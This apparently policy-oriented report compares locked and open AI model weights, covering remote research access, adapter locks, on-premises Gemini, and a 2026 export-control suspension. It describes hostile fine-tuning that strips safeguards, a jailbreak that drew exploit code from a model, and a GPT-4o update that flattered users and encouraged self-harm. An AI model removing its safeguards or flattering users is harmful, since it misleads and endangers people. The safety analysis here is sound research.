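For many researchers, this service is more useful than a download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available, but they are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, so running it requires many chips. In the team's tests, experiments on models of 3 billion parameters or more ran faster remotely than on the researcher's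 own cluster. A small laboratory might learn more from a locked model with a good remote service than from open weights it doesn't have the hardware to run.

However, NDIF has so far demonstrated this only with open models. Those listed in its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss-20B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the service doesn't reach closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system. Anthropic already had a similar tool for its own staff, called Garçon, for inspecting large models on a remote cluster. Garçon lets users run any code, which may be acceptable when the users are employees but would be risky if they were strangers.

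A tool that can return any value from inside a model can also return the weights. As a defence, NDIF's founder, David Bau, proposed limiting how much data leaves the service, since most legitimate experiments need only small downloads (*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau 2024). If all users combined could download one gigabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years. But if 1,000 users each had a separate allowance of one gigabyte a day, together they could steal it in a day. The limit therefore has to be shared by everyone who might cooperate, like the ration on answers from an OML model.

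The system also reveals the model's architecture, because researchers must download the model's structure, without its weights, to write an experiment. Companies that keep their architectures secret would have to publish them or build a less flexible tool.

NNsight also runs on users' own hardware, so the owner of a locked model could include it in the approved software. A university could then run experiments on site without the owner or NDIF seeing what it was testing. On a sealed offline copy, the protected hardware alone would have to enforce the limit on outgoing data, and a thief could spend years extracting the weights without anyone noticing.

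### A study that attacked its own models

Some safety research involves trying to make a model dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never learned about a dangerous subject would be hard to teach later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

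The team then attacked the models in three ways. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. They altered the models' activations to push the models towards correct answers. They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated text to see whether ordinary adaptation would undo the protection.

The filtered models withstood over ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information. The team measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results don't show directly whether anyone could use the models to make a weapon.

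A lock on another company's model wouldn't have stopped the team from training its own. The team also used existing models as tools. For example, Llama 3.3 70B produced the filter's keyword list, and a locked copy could have done the same.

The attacks would have been harder to carry out on a locked model. They could technically be run inside protected hardware, and the hostile fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two chips. But the owner would have had to let outsiders train the model on text about biological threats, which a lock kept for safety should prevent. An owner might make an exception for this team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, but refuse an unknown student with the same plan.

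The researchers also published their models, data and code, so anyone can try a new attack on the same models. If they had started from a locked model, they could still have published their method and results, but others would have needed the owner's permission to repeat the attack or improve on it.

### How fine-tuning can coexist with a lock

Most people who fine-tune a model do so for ordinary purposes, such as teaching it a company's vocabulary. They can often leave the original weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour.

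The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. If *W* is one of these, LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so the model uses

*W + BA*

in place of *W*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. The customer can keep *A* and *B* while the owner keeps *W* secret.

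Training an adapter still requires the original weights, because it involves calculating how each change to the adapter would affect the whole model's output. With a locked model, this has to happen inside protected hardware, which takes in the customer's data and an approved training program and outputs the adapter. The customer's data can stay private, just as an auditor's questions can.

The owner has to check the training program carefully, since a malicious one could copy the original weights into the adapter file. Limiting the file's size doesn't prevent this. In the example above, the adapter is 1/128 the size of the original matrix, so 128 runs of a malicious program could copy out the whole matrix.

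*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes a different method, AdaLoc, in which part of the model serves as the key. The owner finds the 5% of neurons with the largest weights, removes those weights from the distributed file and stores them separately. The file is useless without them, and an authorised user puts them back to run the model. Anyone who adapts the model changes only these weights. The distributed file stays the same, so it remains useless without the key, and the owner doesn't have to send it out again after each update.

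Large weights make a good key because removing them does the most damage, and because fine-tuning tends to change them most anyway. In the experiments, updating only the key usually worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model on images, but less well on some language tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy after full fine-tuning | Accuracy after updating only the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | ResNet-152 | 87.35% | 88.88% |
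| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | ConvNeXt-V2 | 97.75% | 98.92% |
| Judging whether a text is positive | BERT | 92.66% | 90.56% |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | DeBERTa | 74.50% | 66.20% |

The lock also still worked after adaptation. When the team adapted a model from handwritten digits to the 100 kinds of object, someone without the key got 1.02% of answers right, about the same as guessing. Three earlier locks let unauthorised users get between 76% and 87% right on the same task. An attacker with a fifth of the training data could raise the AdaLoc model's accuracy only to 6.1%. On an easier task with ten kinds of clothing, the same attack reached 28.3%, compared with 92.6% for an authorised user.

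AdaLoc was tested on small models that sort images or short texts into categories. The results don't show that the method would work on a large model that writes text, where an owner might care about thousands of different abilities. AdaLoc also still needs protected hardware, because a customer who could read the key would have all the weights. Both the key and the training have to stay inside that hardware.

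### What happened to Apple's adapters

A model owner's decisions can affect people who have adapted the model. For example, recent iPhones and Macs contain an Apple language model that other companies' apps can use. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) announced that developers could train LoRA adapters for it. Developers who had joined Apple's paid programme and accepted its terms could train and test an adapter freely, but they had to request special permission from Apple before using one in a released app.

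Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, because it corrects a particular set of weights and no longer fits when those weights change. In August 2025 a developer reported on an Apple forum that a newly trained adapter wouldn't load on a test version of macOS because the base model recorded in the adapter didn't match the model on the computer. To support different versions of the operating system, developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the training toolkit.

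Apple then ended the arrangement. In Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on the same forum, a developer asked for a toolkit for version 27 of the operating systems and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of that version. A developer who had built an app around an adapter would have to use prompts alone or switch to another on-device model, which Apple allows. The change probably affected few apps, since Apple had warned in its documentation, as Crosley quotes it, that adapters take up a lot of storage and were not recommended for most apps.

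With an open model, the developer could have kept the old version and shipped it with the app. A customer with a sealed offline copy could also keep both the original model and the adapter. By renewing only the newest version, the owner of a leased model could do what Apple did. An owner who wanted customers to invest in adaptation would therefore have to promise to support each version for a fixed period, preferably long enough for them to recover the cost of training.

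### Fine-tuning can undo safeguards

All these methods protect the secrecy of the weights, but none prevents a customer from training the model to do something harmful. Retraining can remove a model's safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which researchers did this through companies' own fine-tuning services.

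Customers can also remove safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on text unrelated to biology.

An owner who locks a model only to prevent piracy can let customers train it however they like while the weights stay locked. An owner who locks it for safety takes a risk by allowing this, because customers can use fine-tuning to restore the abilities the safeguards were meant to suppress. If the owner instead vets every change, customers can adapt the model only in ways the owner accepts.

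Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the owner would have to test the adapted model as well as check the data. Protected hardware could run the test automatically, for instance by loading an adapter only if the model still refused a set of dangerous requests. The customer's data would stay private, and a hospital that wanted notes in its own format would probably pass without noticing the test. But a poison-control centre might fail because it needs a model that will discuss lethal doses, and would then have to persuade the owner to make an exception. Some harmful adapters would also pass, since a fixed set of requests can't cover everything.

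Vetting has advantages for the public. Kembery and colleagues suggest that developers support more uses through reversible forms of access such as fine-tuning services. If an approved change turned out to be dangerous, the owner of a leased model could refuse to renew the lease, whereas a changed version of an open model might already have spread.

Vetted fine-tuning gives customers only the adaptations that the model's owner understands and approves of. With open weights, they could also adapt the model for purposes its developer has never heard of or dislikes. Vetted fine-tuning may be enough for most businesses, but it isn't enough for researchers who study how safeguards fail, because they deliberately make models that would fail the owner's test.

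Bucknall and Trager propose giving trusted researchers deeper access. A board independent of the company's own research would decide who gets it. This would help established teams, but Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that confidentiality agreements could limit what those researchers publish.

Filtering the training data might ease the dilemma. Fine-tuning filtered models on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, so their owners could let customers adapt them with much less supervision. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could supply the missing knowledge separately to users it trusts. However, Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. It may also be unsuitable for computer security, where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders.

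If filtering did work well enough to make unsupervised fine-tuning safe, there would also be less reason to lock the weights, because a model that customers can safely train on anything is probably almost safe enough to release openly.

### Repeating an experiment after a model is withdrawn

Some experiments need only prompts and answers, but other researchers can't repeat them unless the same model is still available. The academics in Bucknall and Trager's study wanted old versions to stay online after new releases so they could reproduce results and make fair comparisons. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends that companies provide clear and stable versions.

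OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why research is difficult without free use of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe how people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which protected users but meant that a researcher who had measured the flattery through the public service could no longer repeat the measurement there. Anyone trying to find out why the model behaved that way would have needed special access from OpenAI. By contrast, people can still study any fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, because the company can't recall the copies.

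A withdrawal can interrupt research even if the model has no known fault. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 to comply with an export-control order, researchers studying either one would have had to stop.

A lapsed lease could prevent researchers from replicating work on a locked model, just as retiring a hosted model can. Suppose a laboratory leases a model for two years, finds that it flatters users and publishes the result after 20 months. Ten months later, a second laboratory doubts the finding. The encrypted file is still on the first laboratory's disk, but the lease has ended, so nobody can run the model to check.

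While the lease lasted, it would still have helped the first laboratory. The owner couldn't have replaced the model unnoticed, and the researchers could have saved every answer and many of the activations. The second laboratory could check the calculations made from this saved material, but it couldn't ask the model a new question. If the first laboratory had used NNsight, it could also pass on the exact intervention graph, but the graph can't be run without a working model.

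With a sealed offline copy, the first laboratory could repeat the experiment for as long as its hardware worked. It could invite its critics to visit, or run their code for them. The critics couldn't take a copy of the model away, however, and if the owner had stopped selling it, everyone would depend on one ageing machine in the laboratory whose result was in dispute.

Researchers who keep the exact version of a model may still misunderstand it. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had apparently never been trained that way. A permanent copy would have let others repeat the observation, but they would have needed information from the developer to correct the explanation.

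An independent archive could solve part of the problem by holding keys to retired models and renewing them for people who want to check published results. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider how to help "victims of access retraction", and governments could do this by funding such an archive. The archive would sometimes have to preserve a model that its owner had withdrawn as dangerous. It would need to restrict who could use that model, so even a researcher who only wanted to repeat an old experiment would have to apply for permission.

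## Private and offline use on locked hardware

Google already sells a locked version of Gemini, its main AI model, to organisations that want to keep confidential data on site or work without the internet. Examining this product can show how much privacy and independence organisations keep when they use a locked model.

### Gemini on customers' own premises

In April 2025 Google announced that it would offer Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software that runs on customers' sites. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025), written for Google, says that organisations with strict data rules had previously had to rely on open-source models, and usually had to put together the hardware and software themselves.

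Google sells an air-gapped version of Gemini, which has no connection to the internet or to Google, and a connected version, which needs a constant link to Google. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), the air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, and early customers included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. The connected version was still a preview in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* says customers may use the preview only for testing and may not show its outputs to anyone else.

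In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on a single server. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell machine with eight Nvidia graphics chips, which customers can keep in their own building and disconnect completely from outside networks. The machine uses confidential computing, which means running software in trusted execution environments.

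Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the server keeps the model only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to return it to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

### What happens to a prompt

Google has published the most detail about the connected version. Suppose a lawyer at a bank asks Gemini to summarise a draft takeover agreement.

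1. Her computer sends the agreement over the bank's own network to an address on the server, with a credential that shows she may use the model.
2. Software on the server checks the credential and converts the text into tokens.
3. The model produces the summary inside a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server whose memory the hardware encrypts.
4. The server sends the summary back over the bank's network.

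The lawyer can read the prompt, and so can anyone at the bank who controls the application she used. Google's software also has to process it in readable form. Google's employees and the people who maintain the server shouldn't be able to see it. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that encryption hides prompts even from the infrastructure's operators. Driggers says that the record of a session on Cirrascale's server disappears when the session ends unless the customer chooses to save it.

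Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises that customers can keep all of their data on their premises, but information about how they use the model does leave. Google says that logging is always on and that the server exports the number of successful requests, the number of users and the amount of text going in and out. It doesn't specify whether the logs can also contain the text of a prompt. Even the counts could be sensitive, because someone who saw them might notice that a bank's staff had sent far more text than usual on the night before a takeover.

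Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* also requires the bank's firewall to let the server contact Google for attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service". The document doesn't explain this service, but the name suggests that it checks whether answers repeat passages from the training data. If it sends any part of an answer to Google, some of the bank's data leaves its premises. A bank with confidential data may want to ask about this before buying.

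An air-gapped server can't send Google any of this while it is disconnected. Customers still have to trust the people who run it, because Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* offer Gemini-type models only as a service that Google operates. Driggers, by contrast, calls Cirrascale's server "completely outside of Google". Cirrascale's terms may differ, but in either case the encryption has to keep the operator from reading prompts.

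### What customers may do with the model

Google treats Gemini as a closed model wherever it runs. Under the terms for the air-gapped version, customers may send requests to Google's generative models, but Google doesn't license the models to them, and they may not download any part of them. Customers who want readable weights can run Gemma, Google's family of open models, on the same platform.

**Fine-tuning.** Google has rules for models that customers fine-tune, but doesn't state in its terms whether they can fine-tune Gemini. At the launch, Shirodkar recommended retrieval instead, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This would let the bank's lawyers get answers based on the bank's own files, but would help less if the bank needed the model itself to behave differently.

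**Choosing a version.** Google Cloud lists only one supported model for the connected version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out in June 2025. For the air-gapped version, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* lists only two models that convert text into numbers for searching, and omits Gemini.

Google manages the software and doesn't make clear whether customers can refuse an update. SiliconANGLE reports that updates need no action from the customer. Google's terms give customers 30 days to install each new release of software they run themselves, but that rule doesn't cover a system that Google operates.

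Customers with a disconnected server have more control in practice. Driggers says a new version of Gemini arrives either through a brief private connection to Google or on a replacement server. The customer would notice any change to the model and could probably delay one by not letting the engineers in. It is unclear how long Google would tolerate this. Google planned to retire the hosted version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 16 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, but that notice doesn't cover copies on customers' premises.

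Driggers explained how a server gets a new model, but VentureBeat doesn't report how a server reloads its existing model after losing power. If the server keeps an encrypted copy on its disks and can obtain the key locally, the customer can restart it. Otherwise, the customer needs a connection to Google or a new server. The machine Google requires for the connected version has six large drives for the virtual machines' data, so an encrypted copy would fit, but Google doesn't confirm that there is one.

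This gap in the documentation matters to anyone who wants a model for emergencies. If a storm cut off a hospital's electricity and internet, the hospital could be left without a locked model until the internet returned, even if the power came back sooner. With an open model, it would only have to switch the computer back on. Batteries or a generator would reduce the risk.

When a contract ends, Google requires the customer to stop using its models and delete them, including any the customer has fine-tuned. Google promises not to use the fine-tuned models itself, even after the contract ends, so from then on nobody may use them. Customers may own the adapters they train, but an adapter is useless without its model.

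Google's air-gapped terms also restrict what customers use the model for. A hospital may use Google's generative AI for scheduling and other administrative work but not for clinical purposes. Google couldn't detect a violation on a disconnected server, but few hospitals would want to base patients' care on a breach of contract.

### How the three locks compare

Google's connected version works like a very short renewable lease. The server must stay in contact with Google, and if contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. The air-gapped version is closer to a sealed offline copy, except that the customer must delete the model when the contract ends and may need help to restart it. Google sells nothing like per-query authorisation for on-premises use, so the comparison for that lock relies on the design in *OML*.

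| | Per-query authorisation | Renewable lease | Sealed offline copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of prompts | The owner may be unable to read them but sees when users send them | Good, if the software exports nothing at renewal | Very good while the machine stays disconnected |
| Use without a network | None | Until the lease ends | As long as the hardware works |
| Steady behaviour | Until the owner stops approving requests | Until the next renewal | As long as the hardware works |
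| Cost | Some designs run on ordinary computers; the owner charges for each use | Protected hardware and regular payments | Protected hardware, probably with a high price at the start |

Per-query authorisation is the worst of the three for this kind of customer because it rules out offline use and reveals when the model is used, even if the owner can't read the prompts. If a newspaper used the model, the owner could notice a week of late-night queries and guess that a big story was coming. The newspaper could hide the pattern by sending fake requests around the clock, but it would have to pay for them.

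With a renewable lease, the owner only needs to learn that the customer still wants the model, so a monthly renewal could reveal almost nothing about how people use it. The customer can also run the model offline for a month between renewals, whereas Google's half-hour limit allows for little more than a brief network fault.

Google may soon allow much longer offline use. In November 2026 it announced plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local companies run for customers with strict rules about who controls their data. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme circumstances. Google hasn't set a date for adding Gemini to the service.

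A sealed offline copy keeps nearly all the privacy of an open model. Neither has to send anything to the developer, and a spy would need access to the building or the customer's network. The customer gives up some anonymity, because the developer knows who has a sealed copy. The customer also has to run software the developer chose.

Costs are hard to compare because Google doesn't publish a price. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API pricing* tells customers to ask their account manager. Cirrascale charges by the user, by the token, or a flat fee for each server. The flat fee is best for privacy, since charging by the token requires someone to report the customer's usage.

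Cirrascale's customers can't share a server, so a clinic with ten doctors would have to pay for eight powerful chips that would be idle most of the time. The machine that Google specifies for the connected version draws up to 11 kilowatts, or about 96,000 kilowatt-hours over a year at full power. Google also expects customers who store its models to guard them with locked rooms, building surveillance and a procedure for escorting visitors.

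An open model of the same size would need similar chips and as much electricity, but the clinic wouldn't pay for a licence or have to guard the weights. It could also choose a smaller model and run it on a much cheaper computer. The clinic has reason to pay for the locked system only if Gemini is better than the open models it could run, or if it wants a supplier to manage everything.

### Running software the customer cannot read

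These comparisons all assume that the owner's software does what the owner promises. A customer can't easily check this, because a locked machine runs only approved programs and may not let the customer examine them. Attestation may not help the customer, although it is meant to address this problem.

Google Cloud uses the term "relying party" for whoever depends on the result of attestation. In the connected version of Gemini, the relying party is Google. The customer signs up for Intel's attestation service and gives Google the access keys. The server then reports to Google, so that Google can be sure the customer hasn't interfered with the software. Google doesn't explain whether the customer can get evidence too. In Google's public cloud, customers can verify the environment before they process sensitive data.

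Even if the bank received the evidence, attestation can't show that an approved program is safe, as OPAQUE's Imran Siddique warned. Somebody would have to read the code to find out whether it copied prompts into a log. Google hired the security company NCC Group (2025) to review Private AI Compute, a separate service that runs on Google's own servers. NCC Group examined documents and code but noted that it had covered some components only partly. A thorough audit of the on-premises software would show what the approved program does, and attestation would show that the server is running that program, so the two together would protect the bank much better than either would alone.

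Google could also publish the software that runs the model. The weights can't send a prompt anywhere by themselves, so the danger is in that software, and an owner could let everyone read it while keeping the weights secret. Cohere plans to do this for its hosted service. Customers would then have nearly the same assurance as people who run an open model with open-source software, but they would have to trust the chip maker.

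Until owners do this, disconnecting the machine is still the best protection. But if the software has secretly recorded prompts, they could leave on the server when it is removed, for instance when Cirrascale replaces it with one that has a newer model. Driggers says the company wipes the old server first. A cautious bank could insist on keeping the drives.

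## Sovereignty when someone else can revoke the model

A bank that runs the model on a disconnected server and keeps the drives is fairly safe from a supplier that wants to see its data. A foreign government using the same model also has to worry that the supplier's own government might order the company to stop serving foreigners.

Sovereignty over AI is the ability of a state or organisation to keep using and changing AI regardless of what outsiders decide. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) links governments' interest in it to their growing dependence on a few companies and countries. Few governments expect to do everything themselves. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that what they want might be better called "AI agency", the ability to make and carry out choices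 that suit their national interests. Governments are likely to seek assured access to foreign models and a domestic fallback, such as a modified open model, in case that access fails.

Many governments are already paying for sovereign AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023.

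### Four parts of sovereignty

Governments use the word for at least four different things:

- data stays under local law;
- service continues even if outsiders want it to stop;
- people in the country can change the model to suit local needs;
- local engineers gain skill by working with it.

A country can have some of these without the others. Switzerland comes close to having all four with Apertus, a model it trained from scratch. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The tradeoff is that Apertus is well behind the best models in general ability.

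Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers partner countries data centres on their own soil and versions of its models adapted to local languages (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). The countries can't inspect or modify the underlying models. The programme helps with data and, to some extent, with local needs, but OpenAI still controls whether the service continues.

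Even data stored locally can be subject to foreign law. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the "sovereign" clouds that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell into three tiers. In the lowest, the American company runs the cloud and adds technical protections, such as letting customers hold the encryption keys to their data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues treat as an admission that American law still applies to them. In the middle tier, a local company runs the cloud, mainly to block demands for data under laws such as the American CLOUD Act. In the highest, local staff with security clearance manage a system disconnected from the supplier's global network.

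### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive computer security.

On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. This applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

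The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details in its letter. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

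If Anthropic's account is right, the product had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the order removed it because of an ability that was widely available elsewhere. Outsiders have had to rely heavily on that account because the government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported only that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

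Lawyers had to guess at the directive's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter "informing" it that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

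It was also unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military uses of AI. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company had to do to remove it. Until it did, a customer abroad could not tell how long the suspension would last or whether another company's model would be suspended next.

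American export controls had until then mainly targeted chips (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The Biden administration had also introduced controls on model weights, but these covered only closed models, according to Just Security. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the weight controls.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning worldwide the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

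Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised American officials earlier access to its most capable future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

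If a ministry in Portugal had built a public service on Fable 5, it would have lost the service on a Friday night because of a letter it couldn't read. Anthropic and the US government would then have settled the terms of the model's return between themselves, and the ministry would have got back a model with a stricter filter.

Foreign governments worried more about dependence than about the jailbreak. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, the main international concern was that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI models. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy expert Saif Khan said he had heard many more calls for sovereignty and expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

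Chinese developers made the same argument to customers. The day after the suspension, Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face later used to investigate its break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Zhipu cited the ban as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, and that Zhipu's shares rose 33%.

It is harder to show that the suspension changed what governments did. CNAS counted 51 new sovereign AI projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, a period that was almost over by 12 June. In February, CNAS (2026) described many countries as hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access, so the June order gave them an example of something they already feared.

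Another such order might be worse for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. In June, American customers lost the models too, and about 100 security experts publicly asked the government to reverse the order. If companies could tell foreigners from Americans, the government could cut off only foreigners and would probably face less pressure at home. Locked weights would make this easier, because the owner usually knows who has each copy.

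### The same order against five arrangements

No government is known to have issued such an order against locked weights on a foreign government's servers, so the comparison below is hypothetical.

Suppose a ministry outside the United States uses an American model to answer tax questions. The model runs on servers in the ministry's own capital. The US government issues an order like the one in June, and the model's owner obeys at once. The order stays in force for a year, and the ministry doesn't try to break the lock.

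| Arrangement | After one hour | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Per-query authorisation | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 30-day lease | Works, unless renewal is due | Stopped | Stopped |
| Sealed offline copy | Works | Works | Works on the machines that survive, without updates |
| Open download | Works | Works | Works, and the ministry can repair, adapt and copy it |

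The supplier of a hosted service can switch the model off even if the servers are in the capital, because it operates them. A supplier's promise to contest the order in court would help only if a judge quickly put the order on hold. The supplier might also still hold the ministry's data after access ends. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customers' data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. Prompts from the day before the June order would have stayed with the company for longer than the suspension lasted.

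Under **per-query authorisation**, the ministry still has the file, but the owner stops issuing permissions and the model gives no useful answers. A ministry that had paid for its own servers in order to be independent would be no better protected against the order than a customer of the hosted service.

Under a 30-day lease, the ministry gets some warning, but how much depends on when it last renewed. It has 29 days to find another model if it renewed the day before the order, but only an hour if the lease runs out an hour after the order.

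The June suspension lasted about 19 days. If many customers had 30-day leases, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month, 19 out of 30 of them (63%) would have had a lease run out during the suspension. For a suspension of *S* days and a lease of *L* days, where *S* is no longer than *L*, the average customer loses

*S² / 2L*

days of use. With *S* = 19 and *L* = 30, this is about 6 days, compared with 19 for a hosted service.

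The same lease could protect customers much better if their machines renewed it every day for a fresh 30 days. Everyone would then have at least 29 days left when the order arrived, and nobody would have lost any use of the model in June. A government that negotiates a lease should therefore ask for a minimum time remaining as well as a total length. Google's plan to let Gemini run in locally operated clouds for up to 12 months without contact could protect customers from all but the longest suspensions, if the full 12 months were always available.

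A 30-day lease only delays the loss of the model if the order lasts a year. The delay may be enough if the ministry has kept its documents and training data in a form another model can use, but any adapter it trained for the leased model would be useless.

The owner can't remotely stop a sealed offline copy of the model, but the order might forbid the owner to repair the machines, approve new software or sell replacements. Suppose the ministry has ten servers and each has a 5% chance of failing during the year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A ministry that expected trouble would buy spares and want evidence that it could restart the model after a power cut without the owner's help.

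It would also need its own staff to run the machines. If the supplier's employees ran them, as Google's do under its terms for disconnected Gemini, the order could require those employees to leave.

The owner might also have to ask for the machines back. A ministry could refuse, but a private bank with a branch in New York would probably obey. So a sealed copy protects a state more than it protects many of the state's companies.

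This protection has a drawback for everyone else. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak in June by adding a classifier to its service. It couldn't have added one to sealed copies abroad without their holders' cooperation, so a serious flaw might have remained open for the whole year. A government worried about a model's abilities is therefore more likely to forbid exporting sealed copies. The strongest models may then be available abroad only in a form that their owner, or its government, can revoke.

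With an openly downloaded model, the ministry can carry on as before. It can also fix security holes in the software, move the model to new machines and give copies to other ministries. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could, for example, refuse to sell the ministry new chips, but that wouldn't stop the ones it already owned.

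### When the next open model doesn't arrive

If a government relies on open models, nobody can take away the version it has, but the developer or the developer's government can decide not to publish another.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of their list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told the newspaper that "core" large models fall in the prohibited category and "important" ones in the restricted category. Companies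 could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

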